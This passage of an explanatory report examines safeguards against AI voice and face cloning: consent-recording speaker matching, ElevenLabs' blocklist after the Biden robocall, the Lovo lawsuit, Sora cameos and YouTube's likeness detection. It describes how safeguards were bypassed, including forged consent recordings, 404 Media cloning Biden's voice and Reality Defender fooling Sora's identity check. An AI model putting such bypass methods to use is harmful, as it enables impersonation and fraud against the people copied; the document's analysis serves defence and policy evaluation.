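The length ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in u. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on direction.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the consent recording gives the vector (2, 1, 2) and the voice sample gives (2, 2, 1). The products of the matching numbers add up to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, and both vectors have length 3, so the similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or 0.89. If the sample came from someone else and gave (−1, 2, 2), the products would add up to −2 + 2 + 4 = 4, and the similarity would be 4/9, or 0.44.

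Third, the system compares the result with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, it would accept the first pair and refuse the second.

In practice, a cold, a cheap microphone or a change of mood lowers the score for two recordings of the same person, while a sibling's voice may score higher than a stranger's. The scores of matching and mismatched pairs therefore overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some pairs. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate.

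Services can reduce the overlap by controlling how people record. Microsoft tells customers to record the statement in the same environment, with the same settings and speaking style, as the rest of the speech. This should raise honest speakers' scores. The recording's length also matters. OpenAI's English sentence has 21 words and takes about eight seconds to read, so the network has little speech to average out a cough or an odd intonation.

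### Choosing a threshold

The following example uses invented figures. A service receives 100,000 cloning requests, and in 1% of them the person who read the consent sentence is not the person in the sample. That makes 1,000 impostor requests and 99,000 honest ones. At the middle threshold, the gate has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 3%.

| Threshold | False acceptance | False rejection | Impostors who pass | Honest requests refused |
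|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 0.5% | 50 | 495 |
| Middle | 1% | 3% | 10 | 2,970 |
| High | 0.1% | 10% | 1 | 9,900 |

At the middle threshold, the gate stops 990 impostors and lets 10 through, but three in four of the requests it refuses are honest. The high threshold stops nine more impostors and refuses 6,930 more honest requests. Whether the high threshold is worth using depends on what an impostor can do with the clone and how much trouble a refusal causes.

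A refusal is probably only a nuisance for most honest users, because they can record again. If refusals happened by chance, a second attempt would leave only about 89 of the 2,970 without a synthetic voice. But the cause often persists. For example, someone whose voice has changed through illness since they made the sample will get a low score every time.

The example assumes that impostors read the sentence in their own voices. A forged recording in the victim's voice is a much harder test.

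### A forged consent recording

The main objection to consent recordings is that the recording can itself be synthetic. It has three premises:

- The service judges a file and does not observe the speaker. OpenAI takes uploaded recordings. Microsoft lets users record the statement in its web portal, but they can also upload a file.
- Other tools will generate the required sentence in the victim's voice. Four of the six services in the Consumer Reports test required only a promise, and anyone can download Qwen3-TTS.
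- A speaker-matching system will accept a good clone as the real person, because it measures how alike two voices are, and a cloning model aims to make them alike.

If all three hold, someone with a public recording of the victim can use a lax service to pass a strict service's check. The strict service then offers little more protection than the weakest tool available.

The first two premises are well supported. The third depends on the quality of the clone and on the match threshold, and neither OpenAI nor Microsoft says how many clones its check accepts. The third premise gets some support from OpenAI's 2024 advice to end voice authentication for bank accounts. A bank that recognises customers by voice uses much the same technology as a cloning service that compares a consent recording with a sample, so a clone that could pass the bank's check might also pass the service's.

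However, a forger who can produce a convincing consent recording already has a clone of the victim's voice. The strict service adds only what the tool used for the forgery lacks, such as a more natural voice or one that can hold a live conversation. This limits the harm a forged recording causes. As free models improve, forging consent for a strict service becomes both easier and less useful.

Strict services can respond to forgery in several ways.

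#### Detectors of synthetic speech

A service could run every consent recording through a synthetic speech detector. The off-the-shelf detector that Baroudi and colleagues tested would be a poor choice. At the error rates they measured on meeting recordings, a service would refuse 16,830 of the 99,000 honest requests in the example and miss 99% of the forgeries made with one Qwen3-TTS mode.

Those figures do not show how well a detector would work on consent recordings. Most people record a consent sentence close to a microphone in a quiet room, which makes it easier to analyse than a recording of a meeting. A fixed sentence may also help, because the service could train a detector on thousands of genuine readings of it. But the service would have to keep retraining the detector, since one that works on today's cloning models may fail on the next ones.

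A service could also look for other companies' watermarks. Microsoft watermarks speech from its personal voice product, and the watermark identifies the voice used. If strict services could read one another's watermarks, they could refuse a consent recording made with a competitor's product. Recordings made with open models could still get through, because a user who runs the model at home may be able to leave the watermark out.

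#### Liveness checks

Accepting only recordings made in a web portal, and refusing uploads, is a simple liveness check. Microsoft's *Guidance for integration and responsible use with Speaker Recognition*, which covers a separate service for recognising people by voice, recommended that speakers read a specific text when they enrol. Microsoft reasoned that reading a set passage, unlike everyday speech, ensures that the speaker is taking part, and also makes them more aware of the process. Like Speechify's phrase, a set passage prevents the use of old recordings of conversation but not of a synthetic voice.

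Requiring a live microphone makes forgery less convenient, but the Consumer Reports testers got past Resemble AI's live recording requirement by replaying a colleague's voice. Such a requirement would also inconvenience voice actors who record in their own studios and send the files to a client.

#### Approved customers

Vetting customers instead reduces the number of impostors who reach the voice check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that approval cuts mismatched requests from 1,000 to 10 in every 100,000. Even if half of those ten used forgeries that passed, the service would create only five unauthorised voices. The low threshold in the table then becomes more attractive, because the middle one would refuse about 3,000 legitimate requests to stop a handful of impostors.

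Requiring approval is probably the strongest of the protections against strangers who want to commit fraud, because they are unlikely to apply through a sales team and explain their business. It also excludes the most people. A small developer or an individual with a legitimate project may never get the chance to submit a consent recording. Approval does little to stop a genuine company with genuine recordings from using them for something the speaker never agreed to.

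#### Traceable accounts

A service that knows its customers can connect a harmful recording with the account that made it. Microsoft's watermark helps with this, and according to OpenAI's instructions, a voice can be revoked. OpenAI also doesn't allow customers to create voices under its zero-data-retention option, which is for those who don't want their data stored. Traceability can deter a customer who has a contract and a reputation to lose, but somebody has to notice the clone and report it. Two American voice actors discovered clones of their voices by chance while listening to a podcast.

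### What Lehrman and Sage agreed to

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings of their voices through Fiverr, an online freelance marketplace. They later sued Lovo, one of the services that accepted a user's word in the Consumer Reports test. J. Paul Oetken, the federal judge in New York who heard the case, had to assume at this early stage that their account was true (*Opinion and Order*, 2025).

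According to the actors, an anonymous Fiverr user hired Lehrman in May 2020 to make recordings for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the client would not use them for anything else, and delivered the files for $1,200 after receiving one. The year before, another user had paid Sage $400 to record what the user described as test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Both clients worked for Lovo, which turned the recordings into two voices, "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", and offered them to subscribers. Lovo replied to the actors' lawyers that its use was "fully permissioned".

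Speaker matching would not have flagged a problem here. The actors had made the recordings themselves, so if Lovo had compared two files from the same actor, the voices would have matched. A match can show that the same person spoke in both recordings, but not what use that person agreed to.

The wording of the consent sentence could have changed Lehrman's decision. He says he would have refused if he had known how Lovo would use the recordings, and he would have learned from either OpenAI's or Microsoft's sentence that the client planned a synthetic version of his voice.

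Neither consent sentence includes a time limit, a fee, or a list of permitted uses. OpenAI's sentence does not identify the customer, and the uses that Microsoft approves appear in the customer's application, which the speaker may never see. An actor who is happy to voice a company's telephone menu might object to hearing the same voice in a political advertisement. The actor and the customer need a separate contract to settle these terms.

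*AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a legal commentary on the ruling, explains that Fiverr's terms gave buyers of voice-over work basic rights, which excluded commercials. Buyers had to pay more for commercial rights and more again for full broadcast rights, and Lovo had bought neither. Lovo argued that the standard terms allowed it to train its model on the recordings, but Oetken found it plausible that the actors' private messages with the clients had replaced those terms with narrower ones. He wrote that making test scripts for radio "self-evidently does not entail creating commercial AI models".

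On 10 July 2025 Oetken allowed these claims to proceed:

- **Breach of contract.** The Fiverr messages could form binding agreements, even though Lovo's staff had used screen names.
- **New York's Civil Rights Law.** It prohibits using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law did not cover digital copies of living people, and Oetken rejected this. He also held that Lovo could not avoid liability by giving the copies invented names.
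- **New York's consumer protection law.** Lovo had promised subscribers full commercial rights to the voices. If the actors never gave those rights, the promise was misleading, and Oetken noted that subscribers could themselves be liable under the Civil Rights Law.
- **Copyright in Sage's original recording**, which Lovo had used in its marketing.

The judge dismissed the trademark claims. He also dismissed the claim that the clones infringed copyright, because copyright protects a particular recording and a clone that imitates the voice in new sentences does not copy one. He dismissed the claim about training because the actors had not explained how training works, but he let them rewrite it.

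The spoken sentence that the services described above record may not count as the written consent the law requires, however carefully it is matched to the voice sample. Oetken did not have to decide whether a recording would count, since Lovo had none that mentioned cloning. The law's scope is also uncertain. The commentary reads it as covering mainly advertising, and raises the question of how much of the actors' loss came from Lovo's advertisements and how much from the sale of the voices themselves.

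The case has not answered these questions. The AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025 and that Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the training claim. Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, which is liquidation under US law, on 27 May 2026, according to its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). The filing automatically suspended the lawsuit. Oetken confirmed this the next day, so he did not hold the hearing planned for 16 June. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224, which would cover little in a class action on behalf of every actor whose voice it had used without permission.

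Another court may address voice rights sooner. In October 2026 a California judge refused to throw out David Greene's suit against Google over an AI voice in NotebookLM, the company's research and note-taking tool (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Greene is a former host on the American radio network NPR.

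## ElevenLabs: a list of voices that may not be cloned

ElevenLabs keeps a list of well-known voices that its customers may not copy, the kind of blocklist OpenAI proposed in 2024. It introduced these "no-go voices" after someone used its software to imitate President Joe Biden in calls that discouraged people from voting. A blocklist requires nothing extra from most honest users, but the service has to compare each upload with every protected voice, and each comparison adds a chance of error.

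### From celebrity clips to the Biden robocall

People abused ElevenLabs' cloning tool while it was still in public trial. In 2023 the tool needed only a one-minute clip of someone speaking, according to PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used to make celebrities*. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* describes two clips that users posted on the message board 4chan, one of a voice like the actor Emma Watson's reading from Hitler's *Mein Kampf* and one of a voice like the commentator Ben Shapiro's making racist remarks about a member of Congress. ElevenLabs replied that it could trace any generated clip to the user who made it. It also considered requiring payment details or full identity documents, and having staff review every cloning request.

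By January 2024, users had to pay by credit card to clone a voice. ElevenLabs' rules still allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell they were hearing a parody.

On the morning of 20 January 2024, Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to a New Orleans magician who was familiar with AI tools. The magician used ElevenLabs to record it in a voice like President Biden's and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The next evening, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, a calling company hired by Kramer placed 9,581 calls with the message. It told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The caller ID showed the number of a local Democrat who was campaigning for Biden and knew nothing about the calls. These details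 come from the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, compared the recording with samples from more than 100 speech generators and concluded that ElevenLabs' software had almost certainly produced it. ElevenLabs then traced the recording to its creator and suspended the account, Murphy, Metz and Bergen (2024) reported six days after the calls in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs*. The company later introduced its no-go voices policy. An earlier version of ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* limited the policy to political figures, including people involved in US and UK elections.

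### Penalties for the robocall

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for showing a false caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. It charged $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its investigators verified, then doubled the total because the offence was so serious. The imitation of Biden helped to prove the intent, but the same message sent from Kramer's own number would not have broken the caller ID law. In February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on robocalls with artificial voices apply to AI-generated voices.

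Kramer refuses to pay, and under a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling, the FCC cannot make him. *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ’s Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that an FCC fine creates no enforceable debt on its own. The Justice Department would have to sue Kramer, and he could ask for a jury to consider the case from scratch.

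A New Hampshire jury has already acquitted Kramer of 22 criminal charges, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Kramer argued the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it. His lawyers added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in New Hampshire. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about the dangers of AI.

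In November 2025 a federal judge ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from making similar calls nationwide. Kramer never appeared in court to defend the case, and he told reporters that he would not pay this award either, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The League of Women Voters, which brought the case with the voters, also sued three companies that helped send the calls, but it did not sue the magician or ElevenLabs.

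The companies settled. Lingo Telecom separately agreed to pay the FCC $1 million and to check its customers' identities more thoroughly. The other two, Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation, promised not to intimidate voters and to adopt a compliance plan, according to the League of Women Voters' *Federal Court Approves a Consent Agreement To Protect Citizens* (2025).

### One upload against hundreds of voices

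ElevenLabs does not explain how its blocklist recognises a voice. Such a system would normally compare an embedding of the upload with a stored embedding for each protected person, and refuse the clone if any of them were similar enough to pass a threshold. A consent check makes the same kind of comparison but requires a match before it allows the clone.

The same error therefore harms different people in a consent check and a blocklist. A false match, in which the system wrongly matches two different people, lets an impostor through a consent check but causes a blocklist to turn away an innocent user. If the system misses a real match, a consent check refuses an honest speaker, whereas a blocklist lets someone copy a protected voice.

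A blocklist can protect public figures without their cooperation, because there are already plenty of recordings of their voices to compare with. But it blocks a listed voice no matter who submits it, so Biden could not clone his own voice unless ElevenLabs made an exception.

The number of comparisons matters a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service protects 500 voices and has a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison. An innocent upload then has a 99.9% chance of passing each comparison, but it has to pass all 500. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it matches at least one protected voice is

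1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

At a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, the service would refuse about 39% of innocent uploads. The formula is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the false match rate per comparison and N is the number of protected voices. At a rate of 0.001%, the share refused falls to about 0.5%. A rate of 0.1% would be very good for a consent check, which makes one comparison per request, but it would make a blocklist of this size unusable.

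Real comparisons are not independent. A list of politicians probably includes many older men with similar accents, and a user who sounds like one of them may sound like several. This would concentrate the false matches on fewer people, so the service would refuse fewer than 39% of users, but it would refuse the same people repeatedly because of their natural voices.

### Why a stricter threshold helps disguised copies

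To reduce the false match rate, the service has to require a higher similarity score for a match. That also makes it more likely to miss protected voices, particularly if someone has disguised the recording, which lowers its score but leaves the speaker recognisable to listeners.

Suppose an ordinary recording of a protected politician scores 0.8 against the stored embedding, and a disguised one scores 0.65. A threshold of 0.6 catches both, while 0.7 catches only the ordinary one. In practice the scores vary, so each threshold catches some of each kind. The table continues the invented example with 10,000 innocent uploads and 100 attempts to copy protected voices, half of them disguised.

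| Threshold | False match rate per comparison | Innocent uploads refused | Ordinary copies missed | Disguised copies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1% | about 3,900 | 1 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| 0.7 | 0.001% | about 50 | 5 of 50 | 35 of 50 |

The higher threshold blocks about 3,850 fewer innocent users but lets 29 more copies through. With a consent check, raising the threshold blocks more innocent users and lets fewer copies through.

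A service could keep the lower threshold and have staff review every match, but in this example they would have to listen to about 4,000 recordings for every 10,100 uploads. In January 2024, five of ElevenLabs' 40 employees worked on moderation, according to Murphy and colleagues.

### 404 Media's test and what changed afterwards

After ElevenLabs announced the policy, journalists at the technology news site 404 Media got around it. *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reports that they cloned Biden's voice and could make the clone say anything they typed. They could also clone celebrities' voices, including Taylor Swift's. New users could get access to cloning for an introductory price of $1 a month.

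The Biden result is more damaging because his voice had prompted the policy. The Swift clone is weaker evidence of a faulty match, because the earlier description of the list mentioned only political figures and Swift may not have been on it. The test shows that the safeguard could be bypassed, but not how often attempts would succeed or how often the system blocked innocent users.

ElevenLabs later widened both the list and its rules. Shortly before the US election of November 2024, ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) described a list of hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. The company had also banned using its tools for political campaigning or to imitate candidates and elected officials. It said it monitored users who tried to generate blocked voices and took action against them. This should discourage repeated attempts,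 although a user who triggered a false match might also come under suspicion.

The current version of ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* refers to "prominent public figures" in general. ElevenLabs is still working to extend the safeguard to other languages, so it may protect people less well when they speak a language other than English.

ElevenLabs gives no error rates for the list. 404 Media ran its test before the expansion, and Consumer Reports used an employee's voice in its 2025 test, so neither measured how well the larger list protects the people on it.

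### Other safeguards in 2026

All users of the cloning tools must provide contact and payment details, which ElevenLabs uses to block accounts linked to fraud or to high-risk locations. ElevenLabs already required a card at the time of the Biden robocall. The requirement may deter people who want to stay anonymous, and it gives investigators a lead, but it does not show whose voice a customer is uploading, as the Consumer Reports test found.

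The check for professional clones is stricter. The user reads lines aloud into a microphone, and the recording should sound similar to the audio already uploaded. According to ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, a user who fails every attempt has to wait 24 hours or ask support staff to look into it. The limit makes it harder to keep trying until a forgery passes, but it also delays honest users. ElevenLabs advises them to avoid background noise and to speak in the same style as in their samples.

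Instant clones do not require this check, according to ElevenLabs' *Safety*. They have the weaker safeguard even though they suit impersonators better, since they need only a short clip, which may be all that a stranger can find. The quality gap between the two products may also be shrinking. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) advertises more authentic and consistent cloning. If that improvement extends to instant clones, impersonators have even less reason to attempt the stricter check.

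Once a clone exists, ElevenLabs relies on tracing and monitoring. Tracing worked in the Biden case, but outsiders first had to work out which company's software had made the recording. When the Bloomberg reporters ran the phone call recording through ElevenLabs' public detection tool, it returned a 2% likelihood that the voice was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. The tool returned an 84% match for a copy that Pindrop had cleaned. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in fake media at the University at Buffalo, ran another copy through the tool and concluded that ElevenLabs had probably generated it. These tests were independent, but they all used the same recording.

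In June 2026 ElevenLabs began adding SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to the audio it generates, and released a free detector for it. Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the watermark survives trimming, speed changes and conversion to other file types, and that the detector seldom flags audio without it. These results come from the company's own benchmarks. Fletcher does not mention telephone calls, which had degraded the Biden recording.

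The watermark first covered speech made by free users or with some paid features, and the company's other products were due to follow in July. According to ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* (2026), nothing made before June 2026 carries the watermark, so the detector cannot identify older clips.

ElevenLabs monitors for abuse using automated classifiers (including one for political content), human reviewers and reports from the public. It may ban offenders or refer them to the police. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the monitoring works, because ElevenLabs doesn't say how much abuse it finds or misses. The company accepts that its safeguards may sometimes block legitimate users or fail to catch malicious ones.

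### People who are not on the list

ElevenLabs' list protects politicians and celebrities. In a family-emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, and a blocklist is unlikely to include that private person's voice. Consumer Reports notes that scammers have already used AI-generated voices for this. Tracing is also less useful against these scams than it was for the robocall, because people rarely record a call from someone they believe to be their grandchild.

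Adding private people to the list would make false matches much more common. With a million protected voices and the lower false match rate of 0.001%, an innocent upload would match about ten of them on average, and the service would refuse almost everyone. To keep refusals at 0.5%, the false match rate would have to be about one in 200 million comparisons. The service would also need a voice recording from each of the million people, most of whom have never used it.

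A consent check avoids both problems because it makes one comparison per request, no matter how many people it protects, and needs no stored recordings of people who have never used the service.

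## Sora and YouTube: enrolling a face so that others can be refused

OpenAI's Sora app and YouTube have both asked people to enrol their faces. Sora recorded people so that it could copy them in short videos made from written prompts, and its rules barred copies of living people who had not enrolled. YouTube records people to find copies of them that others have uploaded. Sora closed in April 2026. YouTube opened this search to more and more people during that year and has begun to extend it to voices.

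### Sora's seven months

OpenAI released the app on 30 September 2025 to invited iPhone users. It made ten-second clips with sound, which users could share publicly or with friends, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025). OpenAI shut the app, its website and the likeness feature on 26 April 2026. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September 2026 as the date other companies' software would lose access. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported a plan to bring Sora back.

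OpenAI said it was closing the Sora app to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure is therefore not evidence that the likeness safeguards failed.

### One recording as both sample and consent

A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded a "cameo", which OpenAI later renamed a "character". WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’* reports that the app told new users to film themselves from several angles and record themselves speaking. They also had to read out a sequence of numbers, according to Willison (2025), a software developer who enrolled in the first week. If the app varied the numbers, they worked like Speechify's one-time consent phrase.

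Sora made the copy from the enrolment recording itself, so it did not have to match a consent recording to a separate sample, as OpenAI's voice service does. Nobody could give consent with their own face and then submit a stranger's, so protection depended heavily on the liveness check.

In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI said it aimed to give users "end-to-end" control of their likeness. The owner decided who could use the likeness and could withdraw permission at any time. The owner could also see every video that featured it, including other users' drafts, and delete or report any of them. Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas* lists the permission settings for a later version that covered pets and invented characters: only the owner, people the owner approves, mutual followers, or everyone. Withdrawing permission stopped new videos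 but did not remove clips that people had already downloaded.

These controls could not cover every use. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist, allowed everyone to use her cameo, and a stranger made a video that showed her pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only similar videos of women, which Notopoulos recognised as fetish content. Willison (2025), who describes the case, doubts that any automatic filter could recognise every fetish.

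OpenAI's own filter tests give some support to that doubt. The company ran thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden videos. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the filters caught 98.4% of the nude or sexual videos that used a person's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4% of the harmless ones. However, a fetish video need not contain nudity or sex, so such a test could count it as harmless. The tests also did not measure how often the app copied someone who had never enrolled.

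By March 2026 owners could turn on stricter limits, which restricted major changes to their appearance and embarrassing situations.

### Impostors at enrolment

Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, got past Sora's identity check within 24 hours. Its researchers posed as well-known executives and entertainers and succeeded with every person they tried, according to Ostrovsky (2025) in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*. Ben Colman, the company's chief executive, said that "any smart 10th grader" could work out the tools involved. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the researchers had "built a sophisticated deepfake system" and that OpenAI was continually strengthening Sora against this kind of misuse.

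OpenAI disputed how easy the attack was but did not dispute that it had worked. How easy it was matters because a check that only specialists can beat still stops most people who want to harass an acquaintance. Reality Defender also benefits commercially when other companies' checks look weak.

Neither company gave the number of people impersonated, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. If the researchers tried five people and the check stopped 45% of attempts, they would still succeed all five times in about 5% of such tests (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five successes would therefore be just about compatible with such a check, but fifty successes in fifty attempts would rule it out.

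Sora gave control of a likeness to the account that enrolled it, so an impostor who passed enrolment would receive the notifications and decide who else could use the face. The real person would probably learn of the copy only by coming across a video, and could then report the character for abuse.

Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, suggested to Ostrovsky that platforms such as Sora should verify users' identity documents, which would make abuse easier to trace. Heiding acknowledged that this would reduce anonymity, which many people value.

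### Famous people who never enrolled

OpenAI's launch policy was to block videos of real people unless they had recorded a cameo. This was fairly simple for photographs. The app refused any uploaded picture that showed a realistic person, so it only had to detect a face without identifying it. Written prompts were harder, because the app had to recognise the person from the words or from the finished video.

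The filters missed some well-known people. During the invitation-only period, users generated footage of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not opted in. Cranston alerted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and on 20 October 2025 he, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*, the union said that OpenAI had apologised and promised to strengthen its safeguards. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who leads the union, had said a week earlier that rights holders could not realistically find every use of their material, MPR News (2025) reported. Most people have no agent or union to get OpenAI's attention as quickly as a star's can.

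Dead people could not enrol, but OpenAI at first allowed videos of them. Users put Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X into invented scenes. Some videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. making racist remarks or stealing from a grocery store. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, publicly asked people to stop sending her videos of him.

In mid-October 2025 OpenAI blocked depictions of King after his estate complained, and it let the estates of other historical figures request the same block, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025). According to Rosenberg's *Forgiveness Before Permission*, the resulting rules barred Sora from depicting living celebrities unless they consented, but allowed it to depict dead ones unless an estate objected.

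OpenAI defended the looser rule for the dead by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. Requiring permission would give estates a veto over satire and unflattering history, and many historical figures have no estate to ask. But an estate can object only after it learns that the videos exist, and by then they may have spread widely. Kristelia García, a law professor at Georgetown, told NPR that acting only after a complaint fitted OpenAI's habit of "asking forgiveness, not permission".

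García added that companies often have little legal reason to act sooner, because rights over a person's likeness vary by US state and may not cover deepfakes. California's protection is among the strongest, giving a celebrity's heirs control of the likeness for 70 years after the celebrity's death.

### Photos of friends and family

OpenAI later relaxed its ban on uploading photos of people. By 23 March 2026, users could turn pictures of family and friends into videos if they attested that everyone shown had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). Self-attestation had done little to stop the Consumer Reports testers.

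OpenAI tried to compensate with stricter filters than it used for enrolled likenesses, and even stricter ones for pictures of children. It also watermarked these videos whenever users shared them. The old rule had been an obstacle for honest users, since someone who wants to animate a wedding photo cannot ask every guest to enrol. But under the new rule, people could no longer stay out of Sora simply by not enrolling. The app closed five weeks after the change.

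### How YouTube searches for copies

Safeguards inside Sora could not affect videos made with other tools. YouTube can look for deepfakes from any generator, but only after somebody uploads them. Its likeness detection resembles Content ID, the YouTube system that searches uploads for copyrighted material, except that it searches for faces. YouTube described the process in April 2026:

1. The owner or manager of a channel, who must be over 18, submits a government identity document and a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days.
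2. YouTube creates a template of the person's face from the selfie video and from videos on their channel.
3. The system searches each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people and lists possible matches.
4. The person reviews the matches. They can ask YouTube to remove a video on privacy grounds, file a copyright request if it reuses their own footage, or leave it up.
5. YouTube decides whether to grant the privacy request.

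The identity document makes it harder to enroll as somebody else than it was on Sora. Without this check, an impostor could use the system to look through videos of another person and file complaints about those videos.

A privacy request does not guarantee removal. YouTube considers whether the video is realistic, whether the uploader labelled it as AI-generated and whether viewers can identify the person, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. It also makes exceptions for parody and satire. A politician who finds a deepfake of themselves may therefore be unable to have it removed.

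The search can also list genuine footage, such as an interview clip that another channel has copied. YouTube does not remove genuine footage under its privacy rules. Because the system checks each video once, when it is new, it would not find deepfakes that were already online when the person enrolled. The person can still report those by hand, and people who have not enrolled can report deepfakes the same way.

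### Who can use it

YouTube began developing the tool in 2024 with Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, and tested it with prominent creators such as MrBeast. In late 2025 it opened the tool to members of its Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of government officials, political candidates and journalists, according to its announcement, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. YouTube would not say who was in the group, even when a reporter asked about President Trump, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026).

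According to *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026), celebrities then gained access through their agents and managers, and the tool is now open to all adults. People still need access to a YouTube channel to enrol, and in April the feature was unavailable in some countries.

YouTube has published little about the results of its likeness detection. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* reports that YouTube described the number of removals as "very small". Harmful deepfakes of enrolled people may be rare, the search may miss many of them, people may choose to leave most matches up, or YouTube may reject many requests. Telling which explanation is right would require the number of matches, the number of requests and the share of known deepfakes that the search finds.

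### Blocked videos and disputed claims

YouTube made the tool more powerful in 2026. Rijo reports in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) that by August a likeness claim could block a video, and uploaders could dispute the claim under one of four categories. A blocked video does not bring a strike, the formal penalty that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel. Unlike copyright owners under Content ID, claimants cannot take a share of the video's revenue. Rijo confirms in *Likeness detection* (2026) that blocking was still possible in November.

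Blocking can limit the harm from a deepfake that is spreading, but it also makes mistakes more serious. When the system only listed matches for review, the enrolled person could dismiss a false one in a few seconds. If a mistaken claim blocks a video, the uploader loses viewers until they win the dispute, and a satirist's video about current news may be out of date by then. False matches also become more likely as more people enrol, just as they do when ElevenLabs' blocklist grows.

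### Adding voices

At first, the tool could not find a cloned voice unless the person's face also appeared. In September 2026 YouTube announced that it would add speaking voices to the tool later in the year. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an extra layer to make matches more accurate. That is a narrower aim than finding audio-only fakes, such as a cloned voice played over a still picture.

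YouTube has a separate tool for singing voices, which it began releasing to musicians and their representatives on 4 December 2026 (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The tool searches for AI-generated imitations of artists who have signed up, and the artist can request removal of a recording or leave it online.

### The price of being searchable

YouTube needs a template of a person's face to compare with the faces in each video, so people who want this protection must give biometric data to Google, YouTube's owner.

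YouTube stores the selfie video, the person's full legal name and the template for up to three years after they last sign in. It deletes them if the person turns the feature off, but details from the identity document remain in a payments profile that the person has to delete separately. YouTube does not use the enrolment data to train generative AI without consent. It asks for a separate, optional permission to use the templates to improve its detection models, and people can withdraw that permission later.

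The main argument against enrolling is that a face, unlike a password, cannot be replaced after a leak. Enrolled people also have to trust a company that offers its own AI video tools to keep its promises for as long as it holds their data. Services can change or close, as Sora did. OpenAI promised to delete Sora users' data permanently, but only after any final period for exporting their videos had ended.

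Enrolling a face seems to make more sense for celebrities than for most people. Photographs of a film star are already widely available, so a template adds little exposure, and deepfakes of stars are common. A private person reveals more by enrolling and is less likely to find a match. Someone who publishes anonymously because of a stalker might badly need the protection but have good reason not to link their channel to a passport.

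Enrolment also affects people who have not agreed to it. To find enrolled faces, the system has to scan every face in each new video, including children's. YouTube processes enrolled people's data on the basis of consent and everyone else's under "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that does not require consent.

YouTube says this is not facial recognition of everyone, because the system can identify only people who have enrolled and immediately discards the data on all other faces. This limit is meaningful because YouTube does not build a file on each person who has not enrolled. But the software still has to analyse a stranger's face to tell that it does not match. Children benefit least, because YouTube scans their faces but does not let anyone under 18 enrol.

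## Civitai's ban on models of real people

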